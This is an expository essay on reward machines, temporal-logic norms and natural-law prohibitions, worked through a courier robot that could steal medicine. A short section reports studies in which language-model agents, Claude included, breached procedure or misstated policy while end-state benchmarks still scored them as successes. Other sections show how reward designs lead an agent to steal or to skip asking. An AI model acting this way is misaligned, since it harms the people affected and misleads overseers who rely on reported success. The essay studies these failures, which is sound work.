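# History-dependent rewards and temporal-logic norms as ways to forbid kinds of action

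## Acts, end states and histories

In reinforcement learning, a designer trains an artificial agent by giving it a numerical reward for what it does, and the agent learns whatever behavior collects the most reward. The reward usually depends only on the agent's current situation and action, but a history-dependent reward depends on the whole sequence of situations and actions so far. A temporal-logic norm is a rule about such a sequence, written in a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", so that a program can check whether the agent has followed it. Researchers use both to make agents respect rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light or not taking other people's property, that an agent rewarded only for results would be free to break.

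Some rules of conduct are meant to hold no matter how much good would come of breaking them. Philosophers and computer scientists have reason to ask whether a reward or constraint over histories can express such a rule. A small example shows most of the difficulties.

### The courier

A courier robot must deliver medicine to a patient. The first shop on its way has the medicine on an open shelf, but when the robot asks to take a box, the shopkeeper refuses. The robot can take the box anyway, or it can walk to a shop farther away and buy one there. The patient gets the medicine either way, so both courses end in the same state if the designer describes states only by where the robot is and what the patient holds.

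A similar, earlier scene appears in Georgia Tech's account of work by the researchers Riedl and Harrison. A robot must pick up a prescription as fast as possible and could rob the pharmacy, deal politely with the pharmacists or wait in line. Without some further signal, the robot would learn that robbery is the fastest and cheapest course. Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, supplied that signal by rewarding the robot for acting like the protagonist of a story. In the courier's case, what is wrong with the taking also depends on an earlier event, the refusal.

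Developers judge present-day software agents by end states too. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined how three language models reached their results on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a retailer. Between 27 and 78 percent of the reported successes involved some breach of procedure. When the researchers counted only tasks that a model completed cleanly on all four of its attempts, no model scored above 24 percent. These figures need some care, because a separate run of GPT-5, one of the three models tested, did most of the judging, and because the breaches include misstating a policy or ignoring a customer's stated preference, which are much less serious than theft. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports similar lapses in runs with a perfect score on τ², a related benchmark that checks the final database and the agent's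 final message. In 128 of 140 runs, Anthropic's model Claude broke the protocol by sending text to the user and calling a software tool in the same message. That breach is minor, but a score that depends only on the end state would have been just as high if the breach had been a grave one.

### What an ordinary reward can and cannot register

The standard model of a learning agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a tuple

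$$\mathcal{M} = \langle S, A, r, p, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $S$ is a finite set of states and $A$ a finite set of actions. The function $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state, $r(s, a, s')$ is the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next step depends only on the present state and action. A policy

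$$\pi(a \mid s)$$

gives the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The return from step $t$ is the sum of all rewards from then on, with later rewards scaled down:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

An optimal policy is one that makes the expected return as large as possible from every state. A discount factor below 1 makes a reward worth less the later it comes, and it also keeps the sum finite. If no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, then

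$$G_t \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \;=\; \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose the designer gives the courier a reward of 1 for delivery and 0 for anything else. If $n$ steps pass before the delivery, the return is $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 1$, stealing and buying have the same return, so the robot is indifferent between them. With $\gamma$ below 1, as is usual, stealing has the higher return because it takes fewer steps. An ordinary discount factor, which the designer may have included for purely technical reasons, thus turns indifference into a preference for theft.

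An ordinary MDP can reward or penalize acts as well as results, without any record of the history, because the action $a$ is one of the arguments of $r(s, a, s')$. A designer who wants the robot never to take anything from any shelf can attach a negative reward to every transition in which the action is "take", and the penalty will apply even if the outcome is good. Reward machines are finite-state machines that output rewards based on what has happened so far, and Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a single state is enough when the reward depends only on the current transition.

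History matters when the kind of act depends on what came before. A robot that takes a box off a shelf commits theft if the shopkeeper has just said no, and accepts a favor if the shopkeeper has just said yes. In both cases the state is the robot at the shelf, the action is taking the box, and the next state is the robot holding it. A reward function that takes only these three inputs must therefore give the theft and the favor the same reward. Breaking a promise also depends on history, as does perjury, since a false sentence is perjury only if the speaker has earlier taken an oath. Punching a stranger is mostly the same kind of act whatever came before it.

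For acts whose kind depends on the past, the reward has to take the past as an input. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, write such a non-Markovian reward as

$$\bar{R} : (S \times A)^* \to \mathbb{R}$$

where the star stands for all finite sequences of state–action pairs. They also recall a standard result that shows what changes. With an ordinary reward and discounting, there is always an optimal policy that looks only at the current state, so the robot could gain nothing by keeping track of the refusal. With a reward over histories it may have to.

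*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) makes the broader claim that reward functions over states and actions cannot capture tasks that depend on history. This is true when the state omits that history. If a designer adds to the state a record of whether the shopkeeper has refused, the reward can again be an ordinary function of state and action, which is the idea behind the extended MDP. Whether a reward is non-Markovian therefore depends on how the designer chooses to describe the world.

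### Writing down a rule about a history

A rule about a history needs names for the things that happen in it. A labelling function supplies them. In the definition that Toro Icarte and colleagues give, it has the form

$$L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of propositions and $2^{\mathcal{P}}$ the set of all its subsets. For each step, $L$ returns the propositions that are true at that step. For the courier, let these be *asks*, *refused*, *takes* (the robot removes a box from the first shop's shelf), *buys* and *delivered*. Applying $L$ along a history produces a trace, the sequence of labels. Leaving out the steps on which the robot only walks, the two courses give these traces:

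- {asks}, {refused}, {takes}, {delivered}
- {asks}, {refused}, {buys}, {delivered}

The last entries agree and the third entries do not. Any rule that tells the two courses apart has to use the third.

Definitions of $L$ vary in ways that matter for rules about acts. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler attach labels to states instead of transitions, so an act earns a label only if it has some effect on the next state. They concede that having a labelling function would be a strong assumption in many real-world problems, and suggest that another technique, such as detecting objects in images, could provide it. For the courier, this means that a person or system has to recognize a refusal when it happens.

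The language for the rule itself is linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf. Linear temporal logic began as a way to specify computer programs that run without end. In 2013 De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, worked out what its formulas mean when the sequence stops. A formula is built up as follows, starting from any proposition $p$:

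$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \mid \circ\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \,\mathcal{U}\, \varphi_2$$

The symbols $\neg$ and $\wedge$ are "not" and "and", from which "or" and "if … then" ($\to$) follow in the usual way. The temporal operators have these meanings at a given step:

- $\circ\varphi$ ("next"): there is a next step, and $\varphi$ is true at it.
- $\varphi_1 \,\mathcal{U}\, \varphi_2$ ("until"): $\varphi_2$ is true at this step or some later one, and $\varphi_1$ is true at every step before that, starting from this one.
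- $\Diamond\varphi$ ("eventually"), short for $\text{true} \,\mathcal{U}\, \varphi$: $\varphi$ is true at this step or some later one.
- $\Box\varphi$ ("always"), short for $\neg\Diamond\neg\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true from this step through to the last.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. "Never take after a refusal" becomes

$$\Box(\textit{refused} \to \neg\Diamond\,\textit{takes})$$

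The formula means that at every step, if the shopkeeper refuses, the robot does not take at that step or any later one. In the first trace, *refused* is true at the second step and *takes* at the third, so the conditional fails at the second step and the formula is false. In the second trace, *takes* is never true, so the formula holds. *Time to Reason* (2026) lists this common form as "Not Succession" among the patterns of DECLARE, a modelling language of ready-made LTLf templates.

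Even this short formula does not quite say what a shopkeeper would mean. If the shopkeeper relents and says yes, taking the box still makes the formula false. With a further proposition *allowed*, the rule

$$\Box(\textit{refused} \to \neg(\neg\textit{allowed} \;\,\mathcal{U}\;\, \textit{takes}))$$

rules out taking only while no permission has followed the refusal. There is a worse gap on the other side. A robot that walks in and takes the box without asking never hears a refusal, and so it satisfies both formulas. DECLARE's "Precedence" pattern closes that gap:

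$$(\neg\textit{takes} \;\,\mathcal{U}\;\, \textit{allowed}) \,\vee\, \Box\neg\textit{takes}$$

Under this rule, the robot may not take something until someone has allowed it, whether or not the robot asked. All three formulas are reasonable translations of "don't take what isn't yours to take", but learning agents trained on different formulas could behave quite differently.

The same language can express end-state goals as a special case. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace, "always eventually $\varphi$" and "eventually always $\varphi$" both mean that $\varphi$ is true at the last step. "The medicine is delivered in the end" has this form, but the rule about refusals does not, because no condition on the last step's labels alone is equivalent to it.

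To use a formula during learning, an agent or its supervisor has to evaluate it step by step without storing the whole past. A deterministic finite automaton does this. It is a tuple $\langle \Sigma, Q, \delta, q_0, F \rangle$: an alphabet $\Sigma$ of possible inputs (here, sets of labels), a finite set $Q$ of states, a rule $\delta$ that fixes the next state from the current state and input, a starting state $q_0$ and a set $F$ of accepting states. The automaton accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends. For every LTLf formula there is an automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is true. "Never take after a refusal" needs three states:

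- "No refusal yet", the starting state. A refusal moves the automaton to the next state.
- "Refused". If the robot takes the box, the automaton moves to the last state.
- "Broken", which no input can leave.

If the shopkeeper refuses and the robot takes on the same step, the state changes directly from the first to the last. The first two states are accepting. The state does not depend on anything else in the history, such as how far the robot walked or how long it queued.

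LTLf cannot express some properties that a finite automaton can check, such as whether a trace has an even number of steps. A finite automaton, in turn, cannot keep an open-ended count, so it cannot check "take no more boxes than you have paid for" unless the designer caps the numbers. Another limit matters more for ethics. De Giacomo and Vardi note that formulas of this family describe the runs that actually happen, not those that are possible. A trace can therefore show that the courier took the box, but not whether the courier could have done anything else.

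### Prohibitions on kinds of act

An act-type prohibition is a norm that forbids a kind of act, such as theft, lying or killing the innocent, whatever good would come of it. In her essay "Modern Moral Philosophy", the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that the Hebrew-Christian ethic characteristically teaches that there are "certain things forbidden whatever consequences threaten". *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019) explains that she thought moral philosophers since Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, had abandoned this idea, partly because they had a bad account of intention.

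The idea is most developed in the natural-law tradition, which derives moral norms from human nature and the goods proper to it. In the *Summa Theologiae* (CCEL edition), Thomas Aquinas separates negative precepts from positive ones. Negative precepts forbid acts that are evil in themselves and cannot become good in any manner, time or place, so these precepts bind at all times. Positive precepts require acts of virtue in the right circumstances. John Paul II's encyclical on moral theology, *Veritatis Splendor* (1993), keeps this asymmetry. A person must always judge prudently whether a positive precept applies, since another duty may be more urgent, but negative precepts against intrinsically evil acts "do not allow for any legitimate exception". In an article also titled *Veritatis Splendor*, the legal philosopher John Finnis (2015) treats these exceptionless norms as the encyclical's central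 teaching.

Temporal logic makes it easier to see why the asymmetry is coherent. The simplest prohibition has the form $\Box\neg p$, where $p$ marks an act of the forbidden kind. An agent that stands still satisfies every formula of that form at once, so any number of prohibitions can bind together at every moment. Positive duties have no such guarantee, since two of them can call for the robot to be in two places. (The point assumes that standing still is an option. For a car at speed it may not be.)

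The tradition classifies an act by its "object", which is what the agent deliberately chooses to do, as opposed to the agent's further goal. If a human courier took the box, the object would be taking the shopkeeper's goods against the shopkeeper's will, and the further goal would be the patient's recovery. According to the encyclical, an act is not good merely because it serves a goal or because the person's intention is good, and choosing a bad object is bad. The encyclical also holds that acts matter for more than the change they produce outside the person, because a deliberate choice also shapes the person who makes it. A reward on end states cannot account for either claim.

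The definition of an act-type prohibition has two parts, a kind of act and a force ("whatever good would come of it"). An LTLf formula can specify at most the kind of act. The formula is true or false of a trace, and the designer decides separately whether making it false brings the agent a small penalty, brings a large one, or is impossible for the agent.

For some prohibitions, whether an act is of the forbidden kind depends on whether an effect is intended or merely foreseen. An effect is intended if it is the agent's end or chosen means, and merely foreseen if the agent expects it but it plays no part in the plan. In the stock example, a terror bomber kills civilians to break a country's morale, while a tactical bomber destroys a weapons factory knowing that civilians nearby will die, perhaps in equal numbers. *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe*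 explains that Anscombe thought the distinction matters morally partly because of its relation to absolute prohibitions.

### Five views

Researchers disagree about how much of this a formal method can capture. One view is that rewards over histories suffice, because a designer who can reward and penalize whole histories can already make the means count. Its tools are reward machines and the restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues, a set of LTLf formulas with rewards that an authority imposes on a learning agent with its own goal. Others object that temporal logic cannot state an obligation, a view associated with Guido Governatori, who works on the logic of legal rules. Neufeld and colleagues accept much of this objection but still use temporal logic. They represent norms by writing formulas for the conditions under which an agent has broken them, and attach a punishment to each formula.

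A fourth view is that prohibitions belong outside the reward, either as a limit on expected cost (a constrained MDP) or in a shield, a component that removes or replaces actions that could break a specification. A fifth view is that the history does not include intention, so no function of the history can single out intended harm.

These views differ on three questions. The first is whether a penalty can amount to a prohibition if a large enough gain might outweigh it. The second is who decides that an act is of the forbidden type, since every formula depends on labels that have already been decided. The third is which encodings, if any, distinguish harm an agent intends from harm it only foresees.

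## The view that rewards over histories suffice

On this view, the courier is indifferent to theft only because of the inputs to its reward function. Once the whole history is an input, nobody needs a special logic of obligation or a separate component for prohibitions.

### Rewarding behavior

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) starts from the problem that an ordinary MDP rewards an agent for being in a state, while people often want to reward something the agent does over a stretch of time. In the paper's example, a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it, perhaps within the last few steps. An unrequested delivery ends in the same state but should earn nothing. The courier's theft has much the same structure, except that the earlier event turns a harmless act into one that deserves a penalty.

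They called an MDP with a reward $\bar{R}$ over histories a decision process with non-Markovian reward, or NMRDP. Nobody can write out such a function case by case, because there are infinitely many histories. Bacchus and colleagues therefore attached numbers to formulas. Each formula $\varphi_i$ comes with a reward $r_i$, and after every step the agent receives the rewards of all the formulas that are true of the history $h$ so far:

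$$\bar{R}(h) = \sum_{i \,:\, h \models \varphi_i} r_i$$

The formulas belong to a backward-looking version of linear temporal logic, since in most settings an agent should earn its reward for what has already happened. "Once $\varphi$" means that $\varphi$ is true now or was true at some earlier step. "$\varphi_1$ since $\varphi_2$" means that $\varphi_2$ was true at some step up to now, and that $\varphi_1$ has been true at every step after it. For the courier, a designer could write either of these lines:

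$$\textit{takes} \wedge \mathsf{once}\;\textit{refused} \;:\; -50$$

$$\textit{takes} \wedge (\neg\textit{allowed}\;\,\mathsf{since}\;\,\textit{refused}) \;:\; -50$$

The upper line penalizes any taking after a refusal. The lower one stops applying if the shopkeeper relents.

Rewards of this kind can also depend on timing. A designer can use three formulas to give a reward of $r_1 + r_2 + r_3$ for coffee that arrives one step after the request, $r_2 + r_3$ after two steps and $r_3$ after three. Bacchus and colleagues claimed only that their language could express a large and useful class of the rewards of interest, not all of them.

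Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, moved the idea to LDLf, a logic that adds regular expressions to LTLf. They also add one proposition for each action, so a formula can mention what the agent did as well as what became true. One of their examples is close to the courier: a robot may enter a restricted area only after it has acquired permission. They write this as

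$$\langle\, ((\neg \textit{restr})^*;\; \textit{permission};\; (\neg \textit{restr})^*;\; \textit{restr})^*;\; (\neg \textit{restr})^* \,\rangle\, \textit{end}$$

Here the semicolon means "followed by", the star means "any number of times" and *end* is true when the trace has stopped. The pattern requires *permission* again before each new *restr*, so one permission covers one entry. Similarly, a shopkeeper who lets the courier have one box presumably doesn't mean to permit taking a second.

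### Reward machines

A reward machine keeps track of the history directly. In the simpler of the two versions that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, it is a tuple

$$\mathcal{R} = \langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle, \qquad \delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F, \qquad \delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$$

$U$ is a finite set of machine states, $u_0$ is the starting state and $F$ is a set of terminal states, which end the task. At each step, the labelling function gives the set $\sigma$ of true propositions. In state $u$, the machine outputs the reward $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$ and moves to the state $\delta_u(u, \sigma)$. In the general version, each machine state outputs a reward function over transitions instead of a number.

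Their running example is an office robot that must fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine has one state for "no coffee yet" and another for "has coffee", and it outputs a reward of 1 when the robot delivers the coffee. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward, so the robot receives no negative reward but loses any reward it could still have received.

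### The courier's numbers

Suppose that delivering the medicine earns a reward of 20, that going to the second shop subtracts 8 for the walk and the price, and that there is no discounting. Suppose also that the robot asks while standing at the shelf, and is in the same state afterward whether the shopkeeper said yes or no. Taking the box is then worth 20 either way, and buying at the second shop is worth 12.

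A designer who has only Markov rewards can attach a penalty $p$ to taking, which makes taking worth $20 - p$. The robot should accept the box when the shopkeeper offers it, which requires

$$20 - p > 12, \quad\text{so}\quad p < 8$$

It should also leave the box alone after a refusal, which requires

$$20 - p < 12, \quad\text{so}\quad p > 8$$

No number meets both conditions. More elaborate Markov rewards also fail. Once the robot has heard the answer, it is in the same state whether the answer was yes or no, and the reward it can still get depends only on what happens from there, so whatever is best after a yes is also best after a no.

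A reward machine with two working states can do it. It starts in $u_0$, and a refusal moves it to $u_1$. In both states, *buys* brings a reward of −8, and *delivered* brings 20 and ends the task. The states differ only in what happens on *takes*, which costs nothing in $u_0$ and 50 in $u_1$. The totals are:

| Course of action | No penalty | Markov penalty of 5 | Markov penalty of 12 | Reward machine |
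|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the box after a yes | 20 | 15 | 8 | 20 |
| Take the box after a no | 20 | 15 | 8 | −30 |
| Buy at the second shop | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The robot steals when the penalty is 5 and turns down a gift when the penalty is 12. With the machine, it takes the box after a yes and walks to the second shop after a no.

The machine still has the gap that "never take after a refusal" had as a formula, and the numbers show how a learning agent would use it. Let $q$ be the probability that the shopkeeper refuses. A robot that asks, and then does the best thing, earns on average

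$$20(1-q) + 12q = 20 - 8q$$

A robot that takes the box without asking always earns 20, so the optimal policy is never to ask. A designer can fix this by starting the machine in a state where taking the box incurs a penalty of 50, and letting it leave that state only on *allowed*. Taking without asking is then worth −30, while asking is still worth $20 - 8q$, which is more than the 12 for going straight to the second shop unless the shopkeeper always refuses. The robot now asks first and abides by the answer, purely because doing so has the highest expected reward. For someone who thinks that rewards suffice, this is a very good result, since it takes only two machine states and a few numbers.

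### The extended MDP

Most learning algorithms assume Markov rewards. To use these algorithms with a reward machine, a designer runs them in a larger MDP, the extended MDP, which Toro Icarte and colleagues build as follows.

- A state of the extended MDP is a pair $\langle s, u \rangle$ of an original state and a machine state. The courier's shelf becomes two states, "at the shelf, no refusal yet" and "at the shelf, refused".
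- The actions stay the same. When action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the machine state changes to $\delta_u(u, L(s, a, s'))$, and the probability of the whole step is the original one:

$$p'(\langle s', u' \rangle \mid \langle s, u \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

- The reward is what the machine outputs at that step, $\delta_r(u, L(s, a, s'))$. It depends only on the present pair, the action and the next state, so it is Markovian.

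Once the machine reaches a terminal state, it stays there and outputs nothing more. Any policy earns the same expected return in the extended MDP as in the original MDP with the machine attached.

The same construction works for formulas. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi proved the general result in 2018, and De Giacomo and colleagues restate it. Take an NMRDP whose rewards come from pairs $(\varphi_i, r_i)$ of LTLf or LDLf formulas and numbers, for $i = 1, \dots, m$. Each formula has a deterministic automaton with states $Q_i$, transition rule $\delta_i$ and accepting states $F_i$. The extended MDP has the state set

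$$S' = Q_1 \times \cdots \times Q_m \times S$$

Every automaton moves in step with the original process, and the reward is the sum of the $r_i$ whose automata have just entered or remained in an accepting state:

$$R' = \sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i \, \mathbf{1}[\,q'_i \in F_i\,]$$

Here $q'_i$ is the state of automaton $i$ after the step, and $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not.

The theorem is that this extended MDP is equivalent to the original NMRDP, in the sense that each original state has a counterpart in the extended MDP, corresponding steps have the same probabilities, and corresponding histories have the same rewards. Because the automata are deterministic, a history fixes the state of each one and so has exactly one counterpart in the extended MDP. The automata do not affect the probabilities. Each automaton is in an accepting state exactly when its formula is true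 of the history so far, so the rewards agree at every step.

A companion lemma covers policies. Every policy $\rho'$ for the extended MDP has an equivalent policy for the original process:

$$\bar{\rho}(h) = \rho'(q_1, \dots, q_m, s_n)$$

where $s_n$ is the last state of the history $h$ and $q_1, \dots, q_m$ are the automaton states that $h$ leads to. The converse also holds. An optimal courier therefore has to remember only the automaton states, and can forget the rest of its day.

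The sum for $R'$ includes an automaton's reward at every step the automaton is in an accepting state, which a designer could easily miss. If the designer puts a reward of −50 on "the robot has at some time taken a box after a refusal", the robot loses 50 on every step from the theft to the end of the task. With a formula that is true only at the moment of taking, the robot loses 50 once per theft.

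The main practical drawback is size. In the worst case, the automaton for a formula is doubly exponential in the formula's length, though Brafman and colleagues report that its size is usually manageable. With several rules, the automata's state counts multiply, so ten rules with three states each could make the extended MDP $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ times as large as the original. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, reports that most methods for learning temporal-logic objectives still translate the objective into an automaton and build a product of this kind. He also finds that existing methods with optimality guarantees need too much training data to be practical.

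The robot must also be able to observe the machine's state. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that without this information an agent could not act differently at different stages of a formula. Suppose the courier always asks, and the designer applies the penalty of 50 but leaves the machine's state out of the robot's inputs. The robot must then follow one policy at the shelf, whatever the shopkeeper answered. Always taking is worth $20 - 50q$ on average, and always buying is worth 12. If the shopkeeper refuses less than 16 percent of the time, the robot does best by always taking, so it will steal after every refusal even though the reward function penalizes that.

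Access to the machine also makes it possible to get more training data from each step the agent takes. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method of counterfactual experiences computes what the reward and the next machine state would have been from every machine state, and adds all the results to the training data. A machine with two working states gives two training examples per step.

When the courier takes a box with permission, it thus also learns that the same act would have brought a penalty of 50 after a refusal, so it can learn something about theft without stealing. The method still converges to an optimal policy when the agent stores its value estimates in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The same researchers' hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each move between machine states, lacks this guarantee because each policy finishes its own stage as fast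 as possible, even when a slower start would make the whole task quicker.

### Why not add the refusal to the state?

A skeptic could say that history-dependent rewards and temporal-logic norms are needed only because the state is badly described, since an ordinary Markov reward is enough once the state records the refusal.

This is correct, and Bacchus and colleagues conceded in their abstract that a rich enough state space can encode the history. But the machine state $u_1$ is the variable for "the shopkeeper has refused", and the extended MDP is the original one with that variable added. The skeptic and the defender of history-dependent rewards therefore recommend the same model, and they agree that a reward can make the means matter. They differ only on whether a person or an algorithm should work out which facts about the past to keep.

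A person can augment the state by hand for one shop and one rule. In general, Bacchus and colleagues write, finding a good way to do so takes "considerable cleverness", and a designer who keeps too much history makes the problem needlessly large. Their algorithm finds the relevant facts by regression, which works out what must have been true of the earlier history for a formula to be true now. For example, the formula "*takes* and once *refused*" is false if the robot is not taking anything now, whatever happened before. If the robot is taking something and nobody is refusing now, the formula is true exactly when "once *refused*" was true one step earlier. This is a single yes-or-no fact, so the algorithm needs to add only one bit to each state.

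Another reason to keep the record apart from the robot's own state is that the people who write the rules may not be the people who built the robot. The restraining bolt addresses this situation.

The skeptic's point does weaken the contrast between judging acts and judging end states. If a designer can always record the past in the state, then "the patient has stolen medicine" can be an end state, distinct from "the patient has bought medicine", and the contrast depends partly on how someone describes the states. Philosophers do something similar when they "consequentialize" a moral rule by redescribing it as a way of ranking outcomes.

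### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

How much do Markov rewards miss if the designer keeps the state description fixed? Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this in finite environments. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function. They consider three things that Alice might mean by a task:

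- *A set of acceptable policies.* The reward must give every acceptable policy a higher value from the starting state than every other policy. In the stricter version, the acceptable policies must also all be optimal.
- *An ordering of policies*, from better to worse, possibly with ties or gaps. The values must follow the same order.
- *An ordering of trajectories* of some fixed length. The discounted returns must follow the same order.

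Their main theorem is that for each of these notions there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward function can express. The ordering of trajectories is the notion closest to the courier's problem, since it lets Alice care about how Bob reaches the goal. The courier in fact supplies an instance. Write $G(\text{yes}, \text{take})$ for the return when the shopkeeper says yes and the robot takes the box, and so on. A Markov return is a sum of separate contributions from the answer and from what the robot then does, so for any Markov reward

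$$G(\text{yes}, \text{take}) + G(\text{no}, \text{buy}) = G(\text{yes}, \text{buy}) + G(\text{no}, \text{take})$$

The designer wants taking to score higher than buying after a yes, and lower after a no. That would make the left side larger than the right.

One of the counterexamples in the paper has the same form. An agent has two actions in each of two states, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one state. Two policies are acceptable, "action 1 then action 2" and "action 2 then action 1". Abel and colleagues show that any Markov reward that makes both of these optimal also makes the two unacceptable policies optimal. This is easiest to see when the agent passes through both states in turn whatever it does. The values of the two acceptable policies then have the same sum as the values of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher values than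 the unacceptable ones. Another of their examples is a task that is simple to state, "always move in the same direction", on a grid where the state is the agent's position. No Markov reward makes the four policies that do this better than all others.

Some ordinary moral rules resemble these tasks. "Treat the two customers alike" also concerns how one choice relates to another, and an agent can break it even when its treatment of each customer would be acceptable on its own. A history-dependent reward can easily express this rule. The machine records what the agent did for the first customer and penalizes a different choice for the second.

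Tasks that no Markov reward can express also turn up in random samples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that expressed them. The share of sets that a Markov reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less similar, though the researchers warn that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

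When a suitable Markov reward exists, their algorithm finds it in polynomial time by solving a linear program. They tried this on a small textbook grid with a goal, a fire and a chance that the agent slips sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Near the fire, the agent moved only in safe directions and relied on slips to make progress. An agent trained with the algorithm's reward learned one of these two policies. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behavior. So even a Markov reward can sometimes convey a preference about how an agent reaches a goal.

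The theorem gives only limited support to the case for history-dependent rewards. It shows that Markov rewards are not enough, but Abel and colleagues leave rewards over histories to future work, partly because they doubt that an agent could learn from such rewards when histories are long. One of their counterexamples also applies to rewards over histories. The acceptable and unacceptable policies in it differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so both produce the same history, and no reward computed from that history can separate them. For example, a courier that would steal if refused, but is never refused, has the same history as an honest one.

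### How the formalisms compare

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 formalisms for specifying objectives, including Markov rewards, reward machines and linear temporal logic. Any objective ranks the available policies. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

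Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, and more, but they are not the most expressive choice. Reward machines and temporal logic can each express rankings that the other cannot, and both gaps matter for prohibitions.

Temporal logic is too coarse for some purposes. In this comparison, its objective is the probability that a formula is true, and a single history either satisfies the formula or doesn't. In an environment without chance, no formula can therefore give three deterministic policies three different ranks. The courier's designer may want to rank accepting a gift above buying, and buying above theft. A reward machine can do this with the numbers 20, 12 and −30.

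Reward machines, for their part, cannot produce an abrupt change in value. A very small change in a policy always makes a very small change in its expected return, but under temporal logic it can make all the difference. Imagine a courier that works forever under the rule "never take anything", and that takes a box with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. The probability that it has kept the rule for $n$ steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. Temporal logic therefore gives this courier a value of 0 for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, however small, and a value of 1 if $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero. With a penalty of 50 per box, the expected discounted penalty is

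$$\frac{50\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

which shrinks smoothly to nothing. The reward machine rates a courier that almost never steals as almost as good as one that never does. Some people will find this sensible, but it is hardly what anyone means by an exceptionless norm.

Two further results limit the claim that rewards over histories suffice, even when the reward can be any function from complete trajectories to numbers. Maximizing the average of such a function cannot express "make this outcome at least 50 percent likely, and beyond that do not care", because if the function favors the outcome at all, a higher probability is always better. Subramani and colleagues also show that no single real-valued function of policies can represent certain lexicographic orderings, in which a lower goal counts only between options that tie on every higher one. "First avoid theft, and only then consider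 speed" is a lexicographic ordering.

They consider only policies that depend only on the current state, so the comparison excludes the courier that remembers the refusal unless the state already records that refusal. They expect many but not all of the results to carry over to policies with memory. They also suspect that nobody can optimize the most expressive formalisms in general, and they did not study the trade-off between expressive power and ease of learning.

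### What a finite machine cannot keep

Like any finite automaton, a reward machine can sort histories into only finitely many classes. Toro Icarte and colleagues state that it can express a non-Markovian reward if the reward depends only on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. It cannot express a reward that depends on anything else, such as how many times the agent has reached a state.

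Suppose a machine has $k$ states, and consider histories with $0, 1, \dots, k$ visits to some place. There are $k + 1$ of these histories, so at least two leave the machine in the same state. From then on the machine responds to both in the same way, even though their visit counts differ.

The machine can still fine the courier a flat 50 for every theft without counting thefts, because the fines add up in the return and the machine does not have to store the total. It cannot impose a fine that grows without limit, such as 50 for the first theft, 100 for the second and so on. A designer can approximate such a fine by letting it stop growing after the tenth theft, which adds about ten machine states.

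Promises are harder to track, because a machine that records which of 20 people still have an unkept promise from the robot needs one state for each possible combination, which is $2^{20}$ or about a million. If the number of people has no upper limit, no finite machine can keep this record. The general definition of an NMRDP still allows all of these rewards, since $\bar{R}$ can be any function of histories, but in the unlimited case there is no finite extended MDP, which is what made such rewards practical to learn from. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that going further would require giving the agent an external memory, which they leave to future work.

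*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), an expanded version of a 2022 conference paper, extends reward machines to handle noisy rewards. In its example, an agent must find equipment, mine gold or platinum and bring it to market while avoiding traps. The reward varies with the purity of the ore and with market prices. An ordinary reward machine cannot represent this variation because it outputs a fixed number at each step. A stochastic reward machine instead outputs a probability distribution, and the environment draws the reward from it.

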